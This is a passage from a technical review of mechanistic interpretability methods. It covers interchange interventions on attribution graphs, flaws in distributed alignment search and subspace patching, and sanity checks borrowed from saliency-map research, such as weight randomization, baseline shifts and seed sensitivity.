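Here $y^\ell$ is the MLP output at layer $\ell$, $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$ on each prompt, and $d_s^\ell$ is the vector the feature writes to that layer. There is no steering strength to choose, because both activations come from real runs. But the default graph for the base prompt often can't predict the result. Features for California and for saying "Sacramento" are inactive on the Dallas prompt, so they aren't in its graph. One would have to add them to the local replacement model and compute their weights with the attention patterns from the Dallas prompt.

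Geiger and colleagues describe methods that learn which features to swap by training a mask on interventions, which can be used rather than choosing the group by reading feature labels. If the best mask for "the state" contained very different features from the ones a reader had grouped, the reader's grouping would be doubtful.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) come close to an interchange intervention in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". They also found a shortcut that provides some of the support for "Austin" without working out the state.

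Lindsey and colleagues began by inhibiting groups of features, setting them to negative multiples of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

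The researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph that led through "California" to "Sacramento". When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements for Texas also worked, but sometimes needed larger activations when the new features didn't represent a US state. The researchers suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism.

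This experiment is more informative than an ablation because it tests whether the model gives a specific new answer. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin", but few would make it output "Sacramento". The replacement features also came from a real prompt with the same structure, as in an interchange intervention.

The main difference is the strength of the change. An exact swap would give the Texas and California features the activations they have on the Oakland prompt, which for the Texas features are presumably zero or close to it. Lindsey and colleagues instead pushed the Texas features below zero and adjusted the strength of the new features case by case. Hanna and colleagues also relied on strong interventions when they made this swap in Gemma-2 2B.

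A strong intervention can hide a shortcut. Suppose the route through the state adds 3 to the "Austin" logit, the shortcut from "Dallas" adds 4, and California features at their normal strength add 3 to the "Sacramento" logit. Suppose also that these effects are additive.

| Texas features | California features | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | off | 7 | 0 | Austin |
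| off | normal | 4 | 3 | Austin |
| −1 times normal | normal | 1 | 3 | Sacramento |

If the answer depended only on the state, the exact swap in the middle row would produce "Sacramento". It produces "Austin" instead, which reveals the shortcut. The stronger intervention in the last row gives the answer the two-step account predicts, even though most of the support for "Austin" came from outside the two-step path. Claude 3.5 Haiku might well have passed an exact swap too, but the published result doesn't show whether it would have.

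Geiger and colleagues similarly distinguish interchange interventions from steering. If swapping variables between real inputs changes the output as predicted, one can control the model through those variables, but being able to control the model through a variable doesn't imply that swapping it would change the output. An activation that has the same value on every input might still change the output when steered, but swapping it between inputs would do nothing, so it can't be part of how the model distinguishes one input from another. The Dallas experiment is therefore good evidence that the state features can control which capital the model names, but weaker evidence that the model chooses the capital through these features at their normal strength.

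A fuller test would use every ordered pair from a large set of cities, which is 2,450 pairs for 50 cities. It would include pairs in the same state, where the swap shouldn't change the answer. The high-level model should also have a second variable for what the question asks about, because a correct swap of the state shouldn't change "name the capital" into some other task.

A hypothesis about a variable also specifies where the model represents it, and Lindsey and colleagues tested this with a poem. Claude ended a couplet with "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were already active on the line break before the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and those for the alternative "habit", and added a "green" feature found in another poem. They repeated this at different tokens, and it affected the final word only at the line break. This supports their claim that the model plans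 the rhyme there, though the intervention was again steering rather than an exact swap.

No published study appears to have measured interchange-intervention accuracy for a hypothesis taken from a transcoder graph. The existing evidence consists of individual swaps with adjusted strengths. Lindsey and colleagues say that the examples they present are successes, and that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A few successful swaps from such examples can't show how often similar hypotheses would hold.

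### Finding the inputs where a hypothesis holds

An accuracy of 60% could mean that a hypothesis is either slightly wrong everywhere or exactly right for some inputs and useless for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They start with inputs that the model answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the hypothesis. Two inputs are consistent if swaps between them, in both directions and for every high-level variable, give the predicted output. They then search for a large set of inputs, called a bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs are consistent. Finally, they train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that bucket.

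The researchers first tried this on a GPT-2 Small model they had trained to compute "(A and B) or C". One internal location seemed to store the answer, with an interchange-intervention accuracy of about 78%. But the bucket contained mostly inputs where "A and B" was false. On those inputs the answer is the same as C, so the location evidently tracked C and not the full answer. By repeating the procedure, they found a variable for "A and B", and then one for A. The results also ruled out the formula "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answer on every input but has different intermediate steps.

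In a more realistic case, Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of ten statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and then asked who had filled a cup. According to earlier research, the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent with this hypothesis. The hypothesis worked well for the first three positions and the last one, but poorly for those in between. On new inputs, selecting these four positions gave an accuracy of 90%, and a classifier based on sparse autoencoder features gave 98%. The autoencoder features were used only to select inputs, and the swaps replaced whole activation vectors.

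High accuracy within a bucket is weak evidence if the swaps in it aren't expected to change the output. Li and colleagues also studied a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B's activations thought to represent the language spoken in a city. Its overall accuracy was 14.3%, but it reached about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. When both cities have the same language, the hypothesis predicts that the swap won't change the language, so a subspace with no effect on the model would also score well. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general. The result for list positions is stronger because its bucket includes four positions, and swaps between them should change the answer.

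For the Dallas hypothesis, a similar analysis could show which cities the two-step account applies to. It might hold for small cities but fail for famous ones that the model links directly to a state capital. A bucket of only Texan cities would be uninformative because the capital would always be Austin. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task and a candidate hypothesis to start from, and that they mostly tested hypotheses with one variable. Attribution graphs usually have many more variables, and errors in several of them could leave few inputs on which all the swaps work.

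### How many swaps are enough

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds statistical guarantees to tests of this kind. The method requires researchers to state which population of inputs and which population of interventions their score describes. The score is then an average over both populations, and a sample of swaps estimates it. If each swap scores between 0 and 1 and the number of swaps is fixed in advance, a standard bound guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$ when

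$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

This requires 738 swaps for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If each swap either succeeds or fails, we can use exact binomial intervals instead. Ten successes in ten randomly chosen swaps would then show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is above about 69%. The swaps in published case studies aren't random samples, so even this conclusion doesn't apply to them.

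Researchers often check results as they come in and stop once the answer seems clear, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee therefore uses wider intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. A version that adapts to the variance of the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2 Small. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, as long as they give those swaps less weight in the average. In the GPT-2 experiments, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

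These guarantees cover only the stated population. Swapping each variable with probability 0.5 tests a hypothesis under much more severe changes than swapping with probability 0.1, and the same explanation can score differently on the two. If researchers choose a bucket of inputs on which a hypothesis works and then report its accuracy on the same swaps, the figure will be too high. They should first fix the rule for bucket membership and then estimate the accuracy from new pairs of inputs.

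## Why passing a swap test may prove little

To run a swap test, researchers must specify where they think the network stores each variable of the hypothesis. They often find the location by training a search to pass that same test, and the search can succeed even when the network doesn't use the variable.

The usual method is distributed alignment search (DAS). A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so DAS rotates a layer's activation vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two inputs, and rotates the result back. DAS trains the rotation so that the network's answers after the swap match the hypothesis's predictions. The rotation is one alignment map, which can be any reversible function from activations to an equal number of new coordinates.

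### Perfect scores from a flexible map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then has a map with which it passes every swap, on any network that solves the task. The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

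- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions suggest why the result holds. Each input produces a different activation vector, so the map can in effect identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables itself and put them in the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the reverse map turns the coordinates into an activation vector that makes the rest of the network give the required answer.

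Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. In one task, a small network had to detect when the vectors matched in both of two pairs or in neither. With rotations, accuracy for the most natural hypotheses fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are hard to find there. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

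They also tested Pythia language models on the Mary-and-John task, with the hypothesis that the model records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. A non-linear map scored 100% on the swap test for models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to do the task at around step 3,000. A random model has no mechanism for choosing the right name, so its perfect score is evidence only about the map.

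The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find the map from limited data. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training, so testing on new names would have exposed this map.

### What linearity assumes

A rotation can't look up inputs in this way, because each new coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the activations. Suppose a layer stores two bits, $p$ and $q$, in separate neurons. A non-linear map can create a coordinate for "$p$ XOR $q$", but no weighted sum separates the inputs where XOR is true from those where it is false. This is the parallelogram constraint from the addition example, and it means a rotation could isolate XOR only after the network had computed it.

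The Pythia results fit this reasoning. With linear maps, accuracy approached 100% only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's own performance. But it sometimes exceeded that performance, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that even a linear map can learn some of the task.

Restricting the map to linear functions assumes that networks store information in linear subspaces (the linear representation hypothesis), but there is growing evidence that they store some concepts non-linearly. A linear test would miss those concepts, while a test with unrestricted maps would accept almost anything. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They lean towards trusting the linear results for Pythia but say they can't justify this formally.

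### Several algorithms for one network

Conflicting explanations of a linear map can also all pass swap tests. Suppose a layer stores $x$, $y$ and $z$ in three neurons, and the next layer adds all three in one step. The hypothesis that the network first computes $x + y$ passes all 64 swaps along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, because any change in $x + y$ changes the output by the same amount. The hypotheses that it first computes $y + z$ or $x + z$ also pass all their swaps, along $(0, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$ respectively.

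Méloux and colleagues counted the alternative explanations of a network that has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR. They found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and on average about 536 consistent ways to read each one as a set of logic gates. They also used swaps to test two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

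The count of subnetworks exaggerates the disagreement, since adding a harmless neuron to a working subnetwork gives another working subnetwork. But the median number of perfect swap matches also rose, from 8 to 3,700, when the hidden layers went from two to five neurons, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match.

Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, up to about four gates. Language models perform far more than four tasks, so they may also have fewer valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to large models, but they think anyone who believes this needs to show why.

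Sun and Toneva also treat a successful match as necessary but not sufficient. There is some evidence that their method, which compares two models without naming an algorithm, can tell algorithms apart. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and made 100 transformer variants of each. Models with the same algorithm scored high on similarity. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01.

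On the Mary-and-John task, average similarity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. The method therefore detects real differences between algorithms, but it relies on linear similarity between activations and, for language models, on an already identified circuit.

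### The dispute over subspace patching

Before the theorem, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had shown how swapping along a single direction can mislead. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ is disconnected, because it varies with the input but the output does not depend on it. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, because the output depends on it but it is always zero. The table shows the effect of swapping along different directions for a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

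| Direction of the swap | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap works as well as the correct one. It reads the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ and writes it to $h_2$, a path the network never uses on its own.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task. They trained a direction in an MLP layer to carry the order of the names. Swapping along it reduced the model's lead for the correct name by 46.7%, although swapping the layer's entire activation slightly increased that lead. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same check lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

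Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the check would also reject $h_3$, the correct direction in the small network. By their calculation, removing the disconnected part of $h_3$ lowers the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8. They get 1.8 because they leave the remaining direction shorter than unit length. An ordinary swap requires unit length, which brings the output back to 5. But at unit length, what remains of the misleading direction also gives 5, so Wu and colleagues are right that the check can't identify the correct direction in this example.

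They argue more generally that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a genuine representation may include such directions. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several components often contribute to one answer, and that three components that each removed half of the answer's lead would together reverse it.

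Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, later found stronger cases. They trained a map to make Pythia-1B behave as if the subject's gender determined the verb's number, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". English has no such rule. A rotation alone had some effect, and a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates had a strong effect.

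The extra linear map can make a swap change the verb when the swap alone would not. For example, suppose one direction records gender as −1 or +1 without affecting the verb, and another makes the verb plural when its value is above zero. For a sentence about a man, the second value is −1. Swapping in the value from a sentence about a woman, along the diagonal between the two directions, adds half of the gender difference to the second value. This raises it only to 0, so the verb stays singular. If the map doubles the change, the second value reaches +1 and the verb becomes plural.

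Their other case is carrying the one when adding two-digit numbers, a step that had been seriously proposed. Searches using rotations had not found this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but a search using the more flexible map appeared to find it. When they removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map used, the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The subspace can control the tens digit, but the model adds almost as well without it. They acknowledge that self-repair could hide a larger role.

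These results support Makelov and colleagues on the main issue, because the swaps have large effects and still lead to a wrong description of the model. *Parasite Features* also proves that linear maps can produce such cases under fairly general conditions, and that rotations can under stricter ones. So the general theorem doesn't apply when the maps must be linear, but a successful swap still isn't trustworthy.

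### Learned swaps that exceed the whole state

A learned swap can also exaggerate a real effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned swaps with swaps of the entire activation vector at the same place, which involve no training. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activation vectors and $w$ the gradient of the output. To first order, swapping along a direction $d$ of unit length has the effect

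$$e(d) = (w^{\top} d)(d^{\top}\Delta)$$

and the effects of perpendicular directions add up to $w^{\top}\Delta$, the effect of swapping everything. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back.

In two dimensions, take $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The whole swap has an effect of 1, but swapping only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and swapping only along the direction perpendicular to that has an effect of −0.207. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, the whole swap has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this case.

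Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last internal state before the output, swapping only the directions found by DAS with its usual training objective had a larger effect than swapping the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. The effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times as large. Most of the excess came from the objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they kept the same starting directions but trained to match the effect of swapping the whole state, the result was typically within 3% of it.

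In six smaller models, learned swaps had larger effects than whole swaps at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, they changed the output even though whole swaps had no detectable positive effect, but these changes were mostly small. The learned direction often exaggerated the effect on new examples too. Even the successful direction of Makelov and colleagues removed 140.7% of the model's lead, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

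### The case for added constraints

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. An early answer required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states that preserved the transitions between them. Triviality arguments convinced many that this requirement was too easy to satisfy. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose causal abstraction as a better account, but they accept that it does not settle which mappings to allow.

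One of their examples is a circuit that checks whether the bits in each of two pairs match and then compares the two results. A different circuit checks the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four bits. A reversible relabeling turns the second circuit into the first, because the result for the second pair follows from the final answer and the result for the first pair. The two circuits therefore agree under corresponding interventions, although only the first has a separate part that checks the second pair. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly notes that such agreement doesn't show where a network represents a variable.

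Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the choice of mappings is best studied through generalization and prediction. The failure on new names in the Mary-and-John task supports them, since a map that had memorized its training data made bad predictions. The inflated effects on new examples show that generalization alone isn't enough. Still, both problems lie in how researchers search for a match, so they are reasons to restrict the search and add controls. Even *Parasite Features* recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check for spurious paths.

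### The freedom left in an attribution graph

Attribution graphs have one such restriction, because nobody adjusts their transcoder features to make a later swap succeed. Each feature is also a linear function of the activations, apart from a threshold, so the map from activations to features is much less flexible than the maps that passed swap tests on random networks. It can still memorize, as Olah's datapoint features showed.

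Choosing a dictionary also means choosing a map, however, and different dictionaries give different graphs. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders as a search for a causal abstraction of the network. *Parasite Features* speculates that an autoencoder could merge a direction that detects one thing with an unrelated direction that steers another. A transcoder feature's encoder and decoder vectors could be similarly mismatched.

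Researchers regain freedom to choose what to test when they turn a graph into a hypothesis. Twenty plausible features can form over a million groups, and researchers can test each group over different layers and at different strengths. If a wrong hypothesis had a 5% chance of passing under each choice, it would have a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent choices. Adjusting the strength is especially risky because it amplifies a change, much as the extra linear map did in the gender example.

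The choice of feature group can also make a swap test trivial. On the Dallas prompt, swapping in a group that contains both "California" and "say Sacramento" features could make the model answer "Sacramento" whether or not it works out the state first. Wu and colleagues made a similar objection to Makelov and colleagues' factual recall experiment, where the learned direction only had to return the answer from the source prompt.

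Researchers could guard against these problems by using some cities to choose the groups and layers, then testing those choices on other cities with exact swaps. They could also compare each result with a swap of the complete MLP outputs at the same layers and positions. If swapping the "California" features alone moved the answer further than swapping the complete outputs, researchers would need to explain why. The larger effect wouldn't necessarily indicate a problem, since other parts of the MLP outputs may work against the answer.

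An attribution graph also predicts intermediate steps, unlike a map trained only on final answers. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at normal strength should activate the "say Sacramento" features and leave the "say a capital" features roughly unchanged. A spurious path could produce the right answer without this pattern.

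## Randomization and stability tests taken from saliency maps

Researchers had a similar problem with saliency maps years before they found that untrained networks can pass swap tests. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that a classifier is said to rely on, usually as a heat map over the pixels. Some of these maps depended very little on what the network had learned, and others changed when the network's answer didn't. Sarpong and Commey trace such failures to the methods' unstated assumptions, but their survey largely excludes mechanistic interpretability. Attribution graphs are at risk of the same failures only where they share the causes.

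### Randomizing the weights

An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image without using a neural network, yet its output can closely resemble a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the trained network. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and recomputed the map each time. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

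Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backward through the network, hardly changed with random weights. For a network trained on shuffled labels, it still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf later found a bug in the original code that had exaggerated this result (*When Explanations Lie*, 2019). In their own tests, however, the map also stayed the same when they randomized the last layer.

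Gradient times input, the older method most similar to an edge weight, gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of an image classifier, the outline of a bird was still visible in the method's map. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed rankings fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, so bright pixels tend to get large values whatever the gradient is. This effect is strongest for sparse inputs, where most values are zero.

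This cause also applies to attribution graphs, because an edge weight is an activation times a weight and most features are inactive. The table shows three sources feeding one target, first with trained weights and then with random ones.

| Source | Activation | Edge with trained weights | Edge with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 | −7 |
| Y | 5 | −4 | 4.5 |
| Z | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

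Both sets of edges rank the sources in the same order by absolute value, but in exactly opposite orders when signs are included. A randomization test on a graph should therefore compare signed edges. Comparing nodes would be even less informative than comparing unsigned edges, because the nodes before pruning are the features active on the prompt, and these keep their readable labels however the later layers use them.

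Keeping the original transcoder during the test can hide the effect of randomization. Suppose a researcher randomizes only the model's last MLP. All features read their inputs before that MLP writes its output, so their activations and the edges between them stay the same. The final normalization can only scale their edges to a given logit by a common factor. For example, suppose the features originally added 8 to the logit and the last error node added 1. If randomization lowered the logit from 9 to 2 without changing the normalization denominator, the features would still add 8, but the error node would add −6. A reader who ignored the error nodes would see no change, although the model might be producing nonsense.

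A fairer test would be to train a new transcoder on the randomized model and show graphs from both models to people who don't know which is which. The method would fail this test if they found the randomized model's graphs as convincing as the original model's.

For the shuffled-label test, one could train a small model on facts that pair each city with a randomly chosen "capital". Two cities in Texas would then usually have different answers, so the state would be useless for finding the answer. A graph that still ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to the answer would be suspect.

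### Dictionaries trained on random networks

The closest evidence is about the features, not the edges between them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples of where it was active, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples had activated the feature.

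The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in small models. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent embedding. The scores then fell to near chance. They therefore seem to depend heavily on regularities in the text, which even a random network preserves.

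In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in the random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A graph of a random network might therefore have plenty of nodes for specific words, such as "Dallas", but few for concepts, such as Texas. Heap and colleagues stress that their result shows only that a high average score is poor evidence that autoencoders have found what a trained model has learned, not that autoencoders miss it.

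Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the dictionary instead of the language model. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder vectors at random values and trained the rest. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, the decoder vectors could move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. The baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on all four standard measures:

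| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding single features that match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behavior | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen dictionaries could still learn a great deal, so their good scores don't show that learned directions are unnecessary. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated direction found in training. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, where the vectors have 2,304 entries, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

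Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial vectors generated from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Each autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. If transcoders behave similarly, a graph could have small error nodes and still lack a rare feature that matters on a particular prompt.

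None of these studies built attribution graphs, so they leave open whether a graph would distinguish a trained model from a random one.

### Rules that ignore later layers

Sixt and colleagues also explained why methods related to Guided Backpropagation are so insensitive. Many of these methods pass a relevance score back through the network by modified rules. One common rule keeps only the positive contributions to each neuron and scales them to add up to 1, so each backward step multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The final map then looks the same whichever output the researcher wants to explain.

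They checked this by starting from random relevance scores at the top of two large image classifiers. With most of the modified rules, the resulting maps had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to one another. Gradient times input doesn't have this problem, because its matrices contain negative entries. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a different account of the same maps, arguing that they represent the input information used in a decision, not a score for each input. In other image experiments, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights.

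The frozen gradient used to compute an attribution graph is also modified, but it keeps its signs, so signed edges and paths avoid this failure.

Influence may not, because it uses absolute values scaled to sum to 1, which is almost the rule that Sixt and colleagues criticized. A small example has two tokens, three layers with two features each, and two outputs, A and B. Each feature takes input from its counterpart in the previous layer with weight 0.7 and from the other feature in that layer with weight −0.3. Output A weights the first feature of the last layer by 0.9 and the second by −0.1, and B reverses these weights. Both tokens have an activation of 1, and there are no constant terms.

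| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the first token | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Influence of the second token | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Signed contribution of the first token | +0.53 | −0.47 |
| Signed contribution of the second token | −0.47 | +0.53 |

The first token supports A and opposes B, but its influence on the two is nearly equal. Each additional layer would bring the influence scores closer together.

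The effect is probably weaker in real graphs, because most features connect strongly to only a few others and many edges skip layers. In the capital-city graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the average path was only a few steps long. One could measure the effect by computing influence separately for two outputs on the same prompt. Almost identical scores would be a failure, because pruning would then keep the same nodes whichever output the graph was meant to explain. The prompts should have two plausible answers with different sources of support. Sixt and colleagues think that people overlooked the problem in saliency maps partly because standard test images contain only one object.

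### Moving the zero point

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether a map changes when the network's computation doesn't. One network read handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. A second read the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The researchers changed the second network's first-layer constants to cancel the shift:

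$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top} m$$

Here $m$ is the vector added to every image and $w$ holds a neuron's input weights. All later activations, outputs and gradients were the same in both networks.

Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline did not. Using a black image as the baseline made the integrated gradients maps match for a uniform shift, but not for a checkered pattern added to every image. Kindermans and colleagues could make unrelated shapes appear in the map of a digit by choosing the pattern they added.

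Zero is a natural baseline for transcoder features, so in an attribution graph this problem mainly affects token embeddings and error nodes. Suppose a model adds the same constant vector to every token's embedding. Part of that vector could be moved into the embeddings without changing what the model computes. If a target received 2 from a token, 2 from a feature and −1 from its constant term, the move might raise the token's edge to 6 and lower the constant term to −5. The preactivation would still be 3, but the token's share of the gross input would rise from 50% to 75%.

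Researchers already make this kind of choice when they decide whether to count the transcoder's decoder biases as part of the error nodes. That decision changes how much of a graph seems unexplained.

The corresponding test requires no training. One would move the average token embedding into the constant, recompute the edges from the tokens, and prune the graph again. If different tokens or features then seemed most important, the original ranking would have depended on an arbitrary choice of zero point. The same could be done with the average error vector. Failing either test would mean that the edges need a stated reference point, not that they are wrong.

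### Small changes to the prompt

A saliency map can also change too much when the input changes slightly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 correctly classified photographs so slightly that people couldn't see the difference and the network's label stayed the same. When they added random noise, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods they tested. The overall shape of the maps changed much less. Deliberately chosen changes had larger effects, and in one picture of a truck they moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck.

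Ghorbani and colleagues don't think this shows that the methods are broken. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, and that sensitivity differs between them. For a small change $\delta$ in the input, the gradient changes by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, so the gradient is the same everywhere only if the network is linear.

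Each local replacement model has fixed weights between its features, but rewording the prompt requires a new replacement model. Thresholds can make the graph change abruptly. If a feature has a threshold of 1 and its preactivation falls from 1.02 to 0.98, its node disappears along with all its edges. The original MLP's output might barely change, in which case the error node makes up most of the difference.

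The dictionary can also split one concept into features for different contexts. For example, the twelve prompts ending in "during" had no active feature in common. These prompts weren't rewordings of one another, but the same could happen with closer variants. Comparing features one by one would then exaggerate the instability, so grouping similar features first would be fairer.

One could run the test by collecting several wordings of a question that get the same answer with about the same probability, and building a graph for each. These graphs should resemble one another more than they resemble graphs for questions with different answers. Some differences would be legitimate because, as Ghorbani and colleagues note, the model may reach the same answer in different ways. Interventions can help distinguish these differences from errors in the graphs. If one graph had a "Texas" step and another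 went straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", swapping the state should affect the answer more on the first prompt. If it had the same effect on both, at least one graph would be misleading.

There is some evidence that related methods are unstable. Zhang and Wang list instability among the known failures of attribution patching, citing work by Méloux and colleagues in which results varied with the prompts and the method's settings. Attribution graphs use different components and a frozen gradient, so they could be either more stable or less stable.

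### Changing the dictionary's random seed

Training a dictionary starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Saliency maps have no such step, because their units are pixels. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies that found sparse autoencoders highly sensitive to initialization, including one by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

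The soft-frozen dictionaries suggest how large these differences could be without hurting the usual scores. Suppose training moves one feature in each of two dictionaries towards the same direction, as far as the limit of 0.8 allows. If their random starting points were unrelated, the two final vectors would have a cosine similarity of only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$.

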